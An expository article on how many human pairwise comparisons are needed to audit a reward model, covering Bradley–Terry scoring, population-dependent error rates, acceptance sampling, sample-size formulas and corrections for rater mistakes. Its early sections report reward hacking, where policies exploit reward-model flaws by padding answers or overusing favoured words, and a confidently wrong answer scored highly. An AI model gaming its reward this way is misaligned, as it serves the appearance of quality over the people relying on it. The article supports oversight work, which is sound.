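# How many human comparisons it takes to audit a reward model

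## What a human check of a reward model measures

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that scores how good the response is. It is usually a language model with a modified output. Developers use these scores to train other language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to pick the best of several candidate responses. No one can read every response that a reward model scores during a training run, so developers check the model on a sample. A human rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the auditor counts how often the reward model ranks them the other way round. What that count measures depends on where the pairs come from and whose judgement counts as correct. The number of pairs needed depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

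### How reward models learn, and how their errors spread

The usual training data are pairs of responses to one prompt, with a label that marks one response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". To turn such labels into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from their match results. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the formula puts the probability that a labeller prefers A at

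P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

A reward model that scores two responses equally gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the training penalty for each pair as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the chosen response. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two, so training raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

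Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every score for a prompt would change no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that the data do not determine the scores for kinds of response missing from the labelled pairs. Scoring rules that differ widely on those responses would fit the data equally well.

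Reinforcement learning tends to find those gaps. The system under training, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward model overrates some feature, the policy produces more of it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff traced the increase to a reward signal they had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. They compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets the signal tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them.

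When developers use a reward model to choose among many samples, a practice called best-of-N, an error can affect users without any training, because the overrated response is the one they receive. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows a long, orderly piece of mathematical reasoning that a reward model placed in the 99.8th percentile of all the responses it scored, even though the final answer was wrong. But Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified class of policies, some errors are harmless and some even speed up training, so counting a reward model's errors does not measure the harm they do.

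### The error rate belongs to a population of pairs

The error rate, e, is the share of pairs in a population on which the reward model prefers the response that the reference judgement ranks lower. The population is all the pairs the auditor wants to know about, and the reference judgement is the verdict that counts as correct. An audit pair is two responses to one prompt that the auditor draws at random from the population and shows to a rater. When the reference judgement is a tie, neither ranking is wrong, so the auditor has to decide beforehand whether to drop such pairs or report them separately.

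An invented example shows how much the population matters. Suppose a reward model has a weakness for length. It errs on 5% of pairs in which the longer response is the better one, and on 40% of pairs in which the shorter one is better. In a benchmark (a fixed public test set) the longer response is better in 80% of pairs, so

e = 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 40% = 12%.

A policy then trains on this reward model and learns to pad its answers. Among pairs of the policy's own responses, the longer one is now better only 40% of the time, and

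e = 0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 40% = 26%.

The reward model has not changed, but with a limit of 15% it would pass on the benchmark and fail on the responses it has to score.

Real reward models show shifts of this size. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models on different mixtures of pairs from a public dataset and pairs sampled from the policy, then evaluated each model on both kinds of pairs.

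| Training pairs | e on dataset pairs | e on the policy's own pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | 23.8% | 41.3% |
| Policy's own only | 37.0% | 34.0% |

An auditor who drew pairs from the dataset would pick the wrong model for this policy. Another reward model supplied all the preferences in place of humans, so the figures show how strongly e can depend on the population but are weak evidence of how often people would have disagreed.

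A reward model that does well on pairs from a large batch of samples may not do well on the top-scoring ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct responses had the higher average score, but the scores of wrong responses often varied more, so wrong responses can still get many of the highest scores. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a related drop with a reward that a language model computes from a checklist, which matched the reference on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model and 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. They counted ties as failures, and random guessing would match about half the time, so ties between two strong responses probably explain much of why the second figure is so low. Their theory also shows that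 errors among the best responses do the most harm to the trained policy, which is a reason to check those responses in particular.

The error rate e also varies with subject matter. On *RewardBench 2*, a widely cited benchmark, the reward model with the best average picked the right response on 98.4% of prompts where the wrong responses were off topic, but on only 66.3% of prompts with precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Each prompt came with one right response and three wrong ones, so these figures are not 1 minus e. Failing on 33.7% of prompts means a pairwise error rate between 11.2%, if only one wrong response scored higher than the right one each time, and 33.7%, if all three did. The same caution applies to the headline numbers in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), which reports top agreement of 94% on the first RewardBench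 and 84% on its successor.

### Whose judgement counts as correct

The reference judgement can be one rater's choice, the majority of a panel, an expert's opinion or an answer that a program can check. Malik and colleagues used a program to check whether instructions were followed, majority votes with a manual check for mathematics, and agreement between two language models for factual accuracy. Where an answer key exists, the auditor doesn't need raters, but most of what people ask of a language model has no key. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a key to check its reward on all 25,600 samples of each training run, which made it possible to track the reward's quality as the policy changed.

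For those tasks, the choice of people matters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with domain experts on the same items from two preference datasets, and the two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of items in one and 8.5% in the other. A reward model that matched the crowd majority on every item of the first set would have an error rate of zero against the crowd and about 9% against the experts. Some of that gap may be chance, because two small panels from a single pool would also sometimes disagree. The disagreement did not change the ranking of whole language models in either dataset, but it matters to an audit that judges pairs one at a time. Three language models tested as judges in the paper all agreed less with the experts than with the crowd, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

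The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference labels are judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, and that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. If the reference judgement has the same weakness, a reward model that favours confident mistakes will look accurate. The auditor should therefore choose the reference according to what the trained system is for. An audit for a medical assistant should use a doctor's verdict, even if crowd labels are cheaper.

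An audit with human raters measures the disagreement rate, D, rather than e itself. D is the share of audit pairs on which the human label and the reward model differ. It equals e when every label matches the reference judgement, but rater mistakes can make D higher or lower than e.

### Why raters compare pairs, and compare them blind

A rater and a reward model can both put two responses in order, but a rater's marks from 1 to 10 are hard to compare with the model's scores. Those scores have no fixed zero, so no score corresponds to a rater's 7, and raters differ in how they use such a scale. The order is also what matters when the scores are used to pick a response, because any rescaling that keeps the order leaves the choice of best response unchanged, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*. Even where labellers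 give marks or strengths of preference, developers most often reduce them to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Comparing pairs discards information. Preferring the slightly worse of two good answers counts the same as preferring dangerous nonsense. The value of e also doesn't reflect what *Discretizing Reward Models* calls oversensitivity, where a reward model gives clearly different scores to two equally good responses and so pushes the policy towards one of them for no reason.

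Blinding means hiding from the rater which response the reward model chose, what score it gave and where each response came from. A rater who knows the reward model's choice may go along with it, which would lower D even though the reward model was no better.

### Three aims and the labels they need

Sometimes an auditor only wants to know whether a reward model ever makes a certain kind of error, such as preferring a response with an invented citation. One clear case is enough to show that it does. If 10% of the pairs in the population produce this error, a random sample of 29 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one such error, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 5%. If 1% do, the auditor needs 299 pairs for the same chance.

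A pass-or-fail decision needs two error rates, which the auditor sets in advance. The acceptable rate, e0, is one at which the reward model should pass, and the rejectable rate, e1, is a higher one at which it should fail. Chance can spoil the verdict in either direction. Alpha is the risk of failing a reward model whose error rate is e0, and beta is the risk of passing one whose error rate is e1. Power is 1 minus beta, the probability of catching the bad reward model. Take e0 = 10% and e1 = 30%, and assume that every human label is right and the pairs are independent. The binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors, then yields these risks:

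| Pairs | Fail the model at | Alpha | Beta | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 or more errors | 4.3% | 23.8% | 76.2% |
| 20 | 4 or more errors | 13.3% | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| 40 | 8 or more errors | 4.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |

With 20 pairs, a stricter limit lowers beta only by raising alpha. It takes more pairs to make both small.

Small human checks often have too little power to support the conclusion that nothing is wrong. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) reports this limitation in its two rounds of blind comparison, which had sample sizes of 24 and 16 and could detect only preferences of about 85% or more. By the standard formula, detecting a 60% preference with 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm takes about 194 pairs, so the paper's rough figure of 300 is on the high side.

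Estimating the error rate usually takes the most human comparisons. The result is a confidence interval. If the audit were repeated many times, a stated share of the intervals, commonly 95%, would contain the true value. If an audit of 20 pairs finds 3 errors, the reward model passes under either limit in the table, but the exact 95% interval for e runs from 3.2% to 37.9%, which includes both the acceptable and the rejectable rate. Narrowing the interval to about 5 percentage points on either side takes about 139 pairs if the true rate is 10%, and 323 if it is 30%. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, needed about 870 human labels on average to reach the same total width of 10 points on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Their intervals also have to stay valid whenever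 the auditor decides to stop, which requires more labels.

This kind of audit combines forced comparisons, which have long been used in sensory science to study how people tell foods or sounds apart, with statistical rules for stopping early. A brief literature search found no published protocol that combines the two to audit reward models, though one may exist. The closest works each cover part of this. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) applies sensory science's triangle test, in which a person tries to find the odd one out of three samples, to audio software. Gao and colleagues use human audits of language-model judges that can be stopped at any time. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models against a set alpha and a tolerable margin, but it uses existing preference labels and looks for a loss of confidence after changes to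 the text, such as typing errors.

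## The number of comparisons when every human label is right

Suppose every human label matches the reference judgement, so that the disagreement rate D equals the error rate e. The only uncertainty then comes from which pairs the auditor draws, and probability theory gives the number of pairs needed. The calculations assume that the draws are independent and that the auditor fixes the number of pairs, n, before seeing any labels.

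### Passing only a perfect score

The simplest plan passes the reward model only if it makes no errors on n pairs. A reward model with error rate e1 ranks one random pair correctly with probability 1 − e1, and all n pairs correctly with probability (1 − e1)^n. The auditor wants that probability to be no higher than beta, the accepted risk of passing a bad reward model. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(beta) / ln(1 − e1), rounded up.

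For a beta of 5% and an e1 of 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 pairs. For an e1 of 1%, the auditor needs 299. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same formula to software that flags AI-written text. To show with 95% confidence that the software wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of human-written documents, a tester needs to run it on 2,995 of them without any being flagged.

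A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same numbers. Because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − e1) is close to −e1 when e1 is small, n is about 3/e1. This is 60 pairs for 5% and 300 for 1%. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, says that the sample in an election audit should be large enough that the auditor would expect three bad items if the error rate were at the limit.

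The plan needs only 59 comparisons, but it fails many good reward models. A reward model that errs on only 1% of pairs has a 0.99^59 = 55% chance of making no errors in 59 comparisons, so it fails about 45% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need an error rate below 0.09%.

The remedy is to allow a few errors and check more pairs. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple search for the smallest such plan. The search starts with no errors allowed and finds the smallest n that keeps beta low enough. If that plan would fail too many good batches, the search allows one more error and repeats. The table shows this search for an auditor who wants to tell a 1% error rate from a 5% error rate, with both risks at 5% or less.

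| Errors allowed | Pairs needed | Chance of failing a reward model with e = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 44.7% |
| 1 | 93 | 23.8% |
| 2 | 124 | 12.8% |
| 3 | 153 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 181 | 3.6% |

The search ends at 181 pairs, about three times as many as the zero-error plan. The auditor has to choose the row in advance. An auditor who starts with 59 pairs and switches to the 93-pair plan if one error turns up, by adding 34 more pairs, will pass a reward model with a 5% error rate 7.5% of the time.

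### Setting both risks

The search solves two conditions at once. Let X be the number of errors among the n pairs and c the largest number that still passes. The binomial distribution gives

P(X ≤ c) = sum over k from 0 to c of [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × e^k × (1 − e)^(n − k)

The auditor needs this probability to be at least 1 − alpha when e = e0, and at most beta when e = e1. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, notes that the two equations have no simple direct solution, so a computer has to search for n and c.

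An approximation shows what drives n. In a large sample, the share of errors follows roughly a bell curve centred on e, with a standard deviation of √(e(1 − e)/n). To keep alpha at 5%, the auditor sets the limit 1.645 standard deviations above e0. To reach 80% power, the same limit has to lie 0.842 standard deviations below e1. Both requirements describe one limit, so

e0 + 1.645 √(e0(1 − e0)/n) = e1 − 0.842 √(e1(1 − e1)/n)

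and solving for n gives

n = [(1.645 √(e0(1 − e0)) + 0.842 √(e1(1 − e1))) / (e1 − e0)]²

This is the one-sided formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*. For an e0 of 10% and an e1 of 15%, the numerator is 0.4935 + 0.3005 = 0.7940 and the gap is 0.05, so n is about 253. The next table gives n for other rates, with alpha at 5% and power at 80%.

| Acceptable rate e0 | e1 is 2 points higher | 5 points higher | 10 points higher | 20 points higher |
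|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 822 | 150 | 44 | 14 |
| 10% | 1,471 | 253 | 69 | 20 |
| 20% | 2,534 | 419 | 109 | 29 |

The gap affects n most because the formula squares it. Chance variation in the observed share shrinks only with the square root of n, so separating two rates that are half as far apart takes roughly four times as many pairs. In the middle row, reducing the gap from 10 points to 5 raises n from 69 to 253, which is slightly less than four times because results also vary less at the lower e1. Within each column, n rises from top to bottom because results vary more as the error rate approaches 50%.

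Halving e1 only doubles n under the zero-error plan, so the plan appears to need far fewer comparisons. This reduction comes from giving up any useful limit on alpha.

The approximation tends to give slightly too few pairs when n is small. For 10% against 30% it gives 20 pairs, which have an exact power of only 76%, as in the earlier table. NIST mentions a correction that adds 1 divided by the gap, here 5 more pairs. With 25 pairs and at most 5 errors allowed, the exact alpha is 3.3% and the exact power 80.7%. Even for 10% against 15%, the exact power of 253 pairs is nearer 78% than 80%. In *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, a guide to the statistics of taste tests, Christensen (2023) sees no reason to rely on the approximation when software can do the exact calculation. The auditor should at least calculate both risks exactly for the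 final plan, since an exact test can lose power when n rises.

None of these formulas works as stated if the pairs are related. *Two Conformal Constructions* warns that documents with the same author or descended from the same prompt can break the binomial model. Several audit pairs built from one prompt can break it too, because a reward model that scores one answer to a tricky question wrongly may well score the others wrongly. To correct for this, survey statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With five pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so an audit that would have needed 253 pairs needs 456. Drawing only one pair per prompt avoids this increase.

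### Acceptance sampling: a verdict without an estimate

Factories have used two-risk plans for most of a century under the name acceptance sampling. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military first applied the method to bullets during the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so inspectors tested a random sample from each lot and accepted or rejected the whole lot based on the result. NIST stresses that the purpose is to decide about the lot, not to estimate its quality.

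A plan's operating characteristic curve gives the chance of acceptance at every possible error rate. NIST works out the curve for a plan that inspects 52 items and accepts up to 3 defects. Used as an audit, this plan would have a 99.8% chance of passing a reward model with a 1% error rate, a 73.9% chance at 5%, and a 22.3% chance at 10%. In the range between e0 and e1, which Klie and colleagues call the indifference zone, the verdict can go either way. The auditor should therefore set e1 at a rate that would be unacceptable. If the auditor sets it higher to save labels, the audit will often pass reward models with unacceptable error rates.

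*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives 5% for alpha and 10% for beta as common choices, and suggests a lower beta where defective items are costly. The 80% power in the table above is less strict, since it means passing one bad reward model in five. For 10% against 15%, 90% power takes 362 pairs and 95% power takes 468. A developer about to train a widely used system on the reward model has good reason to pay for the extra pairs, because one bad reward model can affect every response the system learns to give.

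Klie and colleagues applied acceptance sampling to annotated datasets, where an expert checks a sample of labels and accepts or rejects the batch. This reduced the sample size by up to 50% compared with estimating the error rate by a confidence interval. Their strict setting separates error rates of 1% and 3%, with an alpha of 1% and a beta of 10%, and is compared with an interval of 1 percentage point on either side. Their relaxed setting separates 2% from 5%, with an alpha of 5% and a beta of 20%, and is compared with an interval of 2 points on either side. They ran 1,000 simulated inspections in each setting on two language datasets with known errors. In CoNLL 2003, 6.4% of sentences contain an error, and in the film-review collection IMDB, the error rate is 2.0%.

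| Dataset and setting | Fixed plan | Plan that can stop early (average) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003, strict | 585 | 92 | 803 |
| CoNLL 2003, relaxed | 278 | 98 | 288 |
| IMDB, strict | 682 | 462 | 992 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 305 | 155 | 260 |

The interval sizes in the table assume that the true error rate equals the acceptable one, which requires fewer items than the other assumption Klie and colleagues tried. Even so, most of the reduction in items comes from stopping early. The fixed plan needs about 30% fewer items than the interval in the strict setting, but in the relaxed setting it needs almost as many on CoNLL 2003 and 45 more on IMDB. The reduction would also be smaller if the auditor accepted a wider interval, which takes fewer items. So an auditor who plans to check a fixed number of pairs shouldn't count on halving the work by testing whether the error rate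 is acceptable instead of estimating it.

IMDB's 2.0% error rate falls within the strict setting's indifference zone, between 1% and 3%, so the simulated inspections gave no consistent verdict.

### Small pools need fewer pairs

Sometimes the auditor only wants to know about a fixed set of pairs, such as a safety test suite with 500 of them. Nobody checks the same pair twice, so every correct pair that leaves the pool raises the share of errors among those that remain. If the pool holds N pairs, b of them errors, the chance that n draws miss every error is

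(N − b)/N × (N − b − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − b − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

This falls faster than (1 − b/N)^n, so the auditor needs fewer pairs. Aslam and colleagues give the example of 400 voting precincts of which 10 have wrong counts. The rule of three asks for 120 precincts, but 103 are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. They also offer a formula that works on a pocket calculator:

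n = (N − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − beta^(1/b)), rounded up.

They proved that its answer is never too small, and in their tests it was at most one too large.

When errors are common, a small pool hardly reduces the number of pairs needed. In a pool of 500, ruling out an error rate of 10% takes 28 pairs instead of the 29 needed for an unlimited population. Ruling out 1% takes 225 instead of 299, and ruling out a single error takes 475 of the 500. For the two-risk plan, a standard correction replaces the unlimited-population sample size n with nN/(N + n − 1), where N is the pool size. The 253 pairs for 10% against 15% then become 203 in a pool of 1,000. Klie and colleagues advise using the ordinary binomial formulas only when the pool is at least ten times the size of the sample, because otherwise the formulas can lead to far more checks than necessary.

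Checking a fixed percentage of the pool is a poor rule. Aslam and colleagues make this point about laws that require election officials to recount 1% of precincts. If 1% of the pairs are errors, checking 1% of the pool misses all of them 36% of the time in a pool of 10,000 and 90% of the time in a pool of 1,000.

The smaller numbers also apply only to the pool itself. A policy in training can generate endless new responses, so an audit meant to cover them needs the full sample, drawn from those responses. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved a related limit for searches that select documents for human review. No number of labels on the selected documents can show how much relevant material the search left out, so the auditor has to sample the excluded documents too. By the same reasoning, an auditor who checks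 only pairs whose responses the reward model scores nearly equally will learn nothing about its confident mistakes.

### What it costs to test every category

A reward model can have a low overall error rate and still do badly in one category. If it errs on 6% of pairs in nine equally common categories and on 50% in the tenth, its overall rate is 10.4%. An overall audit of 253 pairs would include about 25 from each category, and finding no errors in 25 pairs only rules out error rates above 11.3%. An auditor who wants the same assurance about each category, such as safety, coding or a supported language, as about the whole needs a full sample from each. Ten categories need 590 pairs under the 59-pair plan and 2,530 under the plan that separates 10% from 15%.

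Running more tests also raises the chance of at least one wrong verdict. Suppose the auditor publishes a separate verdict for each of ten categories, and the reward model errs on 5% of pairs in every category. With 59 pairs each, the chance that at least one category passes is about 39%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. With a beta of 0.5% for each category, the zero-error formula gives 104 pairs instead of 59. For an e1 of 10%, it gives 51 instead of 29. The number of pairs per test grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so a hundred categories would need 149 pairs each. The correction therefore raises the total number of pairs by a much smaller factor than the extra categories do, because each category needs its own full sample.

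The auditor may instead require the reward model to pass in every category. Beta then needs no correction, because a reward model that is bad in any category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test. But a good reward model becomes more likely to fail. One with a 1% error rate in all ten categories would pass ten 59-pair tests only 0.3% of the time, and ten 181-pair tests 69% of the time. To keep the total risk of a false failure at 5%, each test needs an alpha of 0.5%, which raises the sample needed to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 15% one from 253 pairs to 461. Ten categories then take 4,610 pairs, about 18 times as many as a single overall test.

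Few auditors can collect that many human comparisons. They need fewer if they choose in advance a few categories where errors would do the most harm, and test only those separately. *Reward Auditor* uses a milder correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the problems it reports. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) drops the fixed quota for each category. Instead, it trains a model during the audit to predict which subgroup is most likely to be weak, and uses more of the labels there. Its simulated audits used 448 science questions, grouped by subject and education level, with a maximum of 250 labels for the whole search. An audit of this kind can find a weak subgroup, pass the system, or run out of labels before reaching either verdict.

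## How rater mistakes raise the number of comparisons

The 253 pairs needed to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 15% one are enough only if raters never make mistakes. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that researchers and annotators agreed on the better response 63% of the time in HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference labels from Anthropic. The 50 people Wu recruited online agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time. If two people are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, 63% agreement means each matches the reference judgement on about 75% of pairs. With a rater accuracy, q, of 75%, the audit needs about 2,109 pairs.

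### From the disagreement rate to the error rate

A human label and a reward model can disagree in two ways. The reward model is wrong and the rater right on a share e × q of the pairs, and the reward model is right and the rater wrong on a share (1 − e)(1 − q). If both are wrong they agree, because a pair has only two responses. The disagreement rate is therefore

D = eq + (1 − e)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + e(2q − 1)

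and solving for e gives

e = (D + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of why they need it. If 1% of a population has a disease, a test that detects 95% of cases and clears 99% of healthy people will come back positive for 1.9% of people, almost double the true share. The medical version, derived step by step in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), uses separate accuracies for sick and healthy people. The audit version uses a single accuracy, q, because it assumes that raters are as accurate on the pairs the reward model gets wrong as on the pairs it gets right.

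When q is 75%, a perfect reward model disagrees with 25% of the labels, and its chance of passing the 59-pair zero-error plan is below one in 20 million. Even if raters were right 99% of the time, a perfect model would fail 45% of these audits. Zero-error plans are therefore useless with ordinary human labels.

The two-risk plan still works if the auditor converts e0 and e1 into disagreement rates. With a q of 75%, error rates of 10% and 15% become disagreement rates of 30% and 32.5%, and the earlier formula (alpha 5%, power 80%) gives

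n = [(1.645 √(0.30 × 0.70) + 0.842 √(0.325 × 0.675)) / 0.025]² ≈ 2,109

The reward model fails if it disagrees with more than about 31.6% of the labels. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of q.

| Rater accuracy q | D if e = 10% | D if e = 15% | Pairs needed (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 15% | 253 |
| 95% | 14% | 18.5% | 398 |
| 90% | 18% | 22% | 601 |
| 80% | 26% | 29% | 1,353 |
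| 75% | 30% | 32.5% | 2,109 |
| 70% | 34% | 36% | 3,500 |
| 60% | 42% | 43% | 15,093 |

If raters are correct with probability q, their mistakes multiply the gap between the two rates by 2q − 1. At 75% accuracy this halves the gap, which on its own quadruples n, the number of comparisons needed. The mistakes also move both rates closer to 50%, which roughly doubles n again.

Rater mistakes also raise the number of pairs needed to estimate e. When e is 10% and q is 75%, an interval of about 5 percentage points on either side takes 1,291 pairs, compared with 139 if the labels are perfect. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of increase for human checks of language-model answers.

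The corrected estimate can also be negative. If 20% of the labels disagree with the reward model and q is 75%, the formula gives an error rate of −10%. Chance alone often causes this in a small sample, since even a perfect reward model would get a negative estimate about half the time. If a large audit gives a clearly negative estimate, either the assumed q is wrong or the raters and the reward model are making the same mistakes.

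### Raters who attend or guess

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a rater who pays attention to a pair with probability η (the Greek letter eta) and otherwise flips a coin. An attentive rater's choice follows the preferences of the population, so if 80% of people prefer response A, the rater picks A with probability 80%. On pairs with one clearly right answer, attention always succeeds and guessing succeeds half the time, so

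q = η + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + η)/2

and η is the same as 2q − 1. A q of 75% then describes a rater who attends to half of the pairs. If the auditor could recognise the guesses and throw them out, 506 pairs would be enough to leave 253 attentive labels. The audit needs the other 1,600 pairs or so only because guesses look like any other label.

Liu and colleagues calculated the minimum number of a rater's labels that an expert would have to check to tell whether the rater is careful or careless. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, it was between 100 and 500 labels per rater. The number is high because most pairs in those datasets are close calls, on which careful raters also disagree with the expert. The researchers propose instead showing some pairs to the same rater twice. An attentive rater usually makes the same choice again, while a guesser does so half the time. This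 test needs no expert, but it measures attention rather than accuracy, so a rater who always picks the longer response would pass.

Asking for reasons doesn't expose bad labels either. Wu's raters chose a response and then had to justify their choice on a page that secretly showed the response they had rejected. They missed the swap in 91% of 200 trials, and their justifications were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write.

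### Several raters for each pair

A majority vote is more accurate than a single label if raters make their mistakes independently. A panel of three reaches the right verdict when all three are right or exactly two are, so its accuracy is

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

which turns 75% into 84.4%. For the task of telling 10% from 15%, the numbers are as follows.

| Raters per pair | Accuracy of the majority | Pairs | Labels |
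|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 2,109 | 2,109 |
| 3 | 84.4% | 944 | 2,832 |
| 5 | 89.6% | 619 | 3,095 |

Taking a majority vote among several raters requires fewer pairs but more labels than using one rater. This helps when pairs are scarce or expensive, for example when each response comes from a long run of an AI agent. If a new pair costs more than about 0.6 times as much as a label, three raters per pair are cheaper than one, and above about 0.8 times, five are cheaper than three. When pairs cost almost nothing to generate, one label per pair is cheapest. With three raters, calling in the third only when the first two disagree reduces the number of labels from 2,832 to about 2,242.

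A different rule saves more when the reward model is usually right. The auditor sends a pair to a second rater only if the first disagreed with the reward model, and counts it as an error only if the second also disagrees. The counted share is eq² + (1 − e)(1 − q)², which is 11.25% when e is 10% and 13.75% when e is 15%. The gap is still 2.5 points, but rates this low vary less by chance, so the audit needs 1,049 pairs and about 1,400 labels. The second rater must not know why the pair was sent to them. The auditor also has to correct the count, because a real error goes uncounted if either rater misses it. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (2024) extends the Rogan–Gladen correction to medical tests combined in this way, and finds that requiring two positive results usually understates how common a disease is.

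All of these savings depend on raters making mistakes independently. Suppose every rater is always right on half of the pairs and can only guess on the other half. Average accuracy is again 75%, but a majority of three is still guessing on the hard half, so the two extra labels don't raise accuracy. Resampling real labels can show how close a task comes to this extreme.

### Finding out how accurate the raters are

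An audit that collects one label per pair can't determine the reward model's error rate, e, unless the auditor knows the raters' accuracy, q, from another source. For example, a disagreement rate of 26% could come from a perfect reward model and raters who are 74% accurate. It could also come from an error rate of 10% with raters who are 80% accurate, 20% with raters who are 90% accurate, or 26% with perfect raters.

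One way to estimate q is to mix in control pairs, whose right answers the auditor already knows, and count how many the raters get right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that control pairs should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary pairs. In their experiments, such pairs revealed more about annotators' behaviour than the usual survey attention checks. They used a reward model to help select the pairs. An auditor shouldn't use the model under audit for this, because the selection would favour pairs that the model gets right.

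Raters may also learn to spot the controls. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can work together to identify them and then answer them more carefully. Reusing a small set makes this easier, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers flag controls that recur.

A harder problem is that pairs with near-certain answers tend to be easy. Suppose raters get 85% of the controls right but only 80% of the audit pairs. A reward model with an error rate of 10% then has a disagreement rate of 26%, and the correction gives

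(0.26 + 0.85 − 1) / (2 × 0.85 − 1) = 0.11 / 0.70 = 15.7%

A reward model that should pass now appears to have an error rate above the rejectable 15%. Controls that are too hard cause the opposite and more dangerous mistake of making a reward model look better than it is. If the auditor assumes a q of 75%, the same 26% implies an error rate of 2%. Both problems go away if experts judge a random sample of the audit pairs and the auditor uses those pairs as the controls.

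The other way to learn q needs no answer key. Two raters label the same pairs independently, and they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracy is equal, the agreement rate, a, is

a = q² + (1 − q)², so q = [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2

An agreement rate of 68% gives a q of 80%. This method measures accuracy on the audit pairs, so easy controls can't distort it, but the estimate will be too high if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the pairs fool every rater, and raters are 89% accurate on the rest. Their overall accuracy is 80%, but they agree on 82% of pairs, which implies a q of 90%. Using that q in the correction would turn a true error rate of 10% into an estimate of 20%.

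Either method only estimates q, and the uncertainty carries over into e. Differentiating the correction formula shows that a small error in q changes e by (1 − 2e)/(2q − 1) times as much. With e at 10% and q at 80%, the multiplier is 1.33. If n is the number of audit pairs and m the number of control labels, the variance of the corrected error rate is approximately

[D(1 − D)/n + (1 − 2e)² q(1 − q)/m] / (2q − 1)²

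With 1,353 audit pairs, the first term alone gives a standard error of 2.0 points. With only 100 control labels, the second term alone gives 5.3 points, and together they give 5.7. Collecting more audit pairs can't bring the total below 5.3, a floor that Choi and colleagues also derive. The two terms contribute equally at about 720 control labels. Labelling 100 pairs twice and measuring agreement gives about the same precision as 100 controls.

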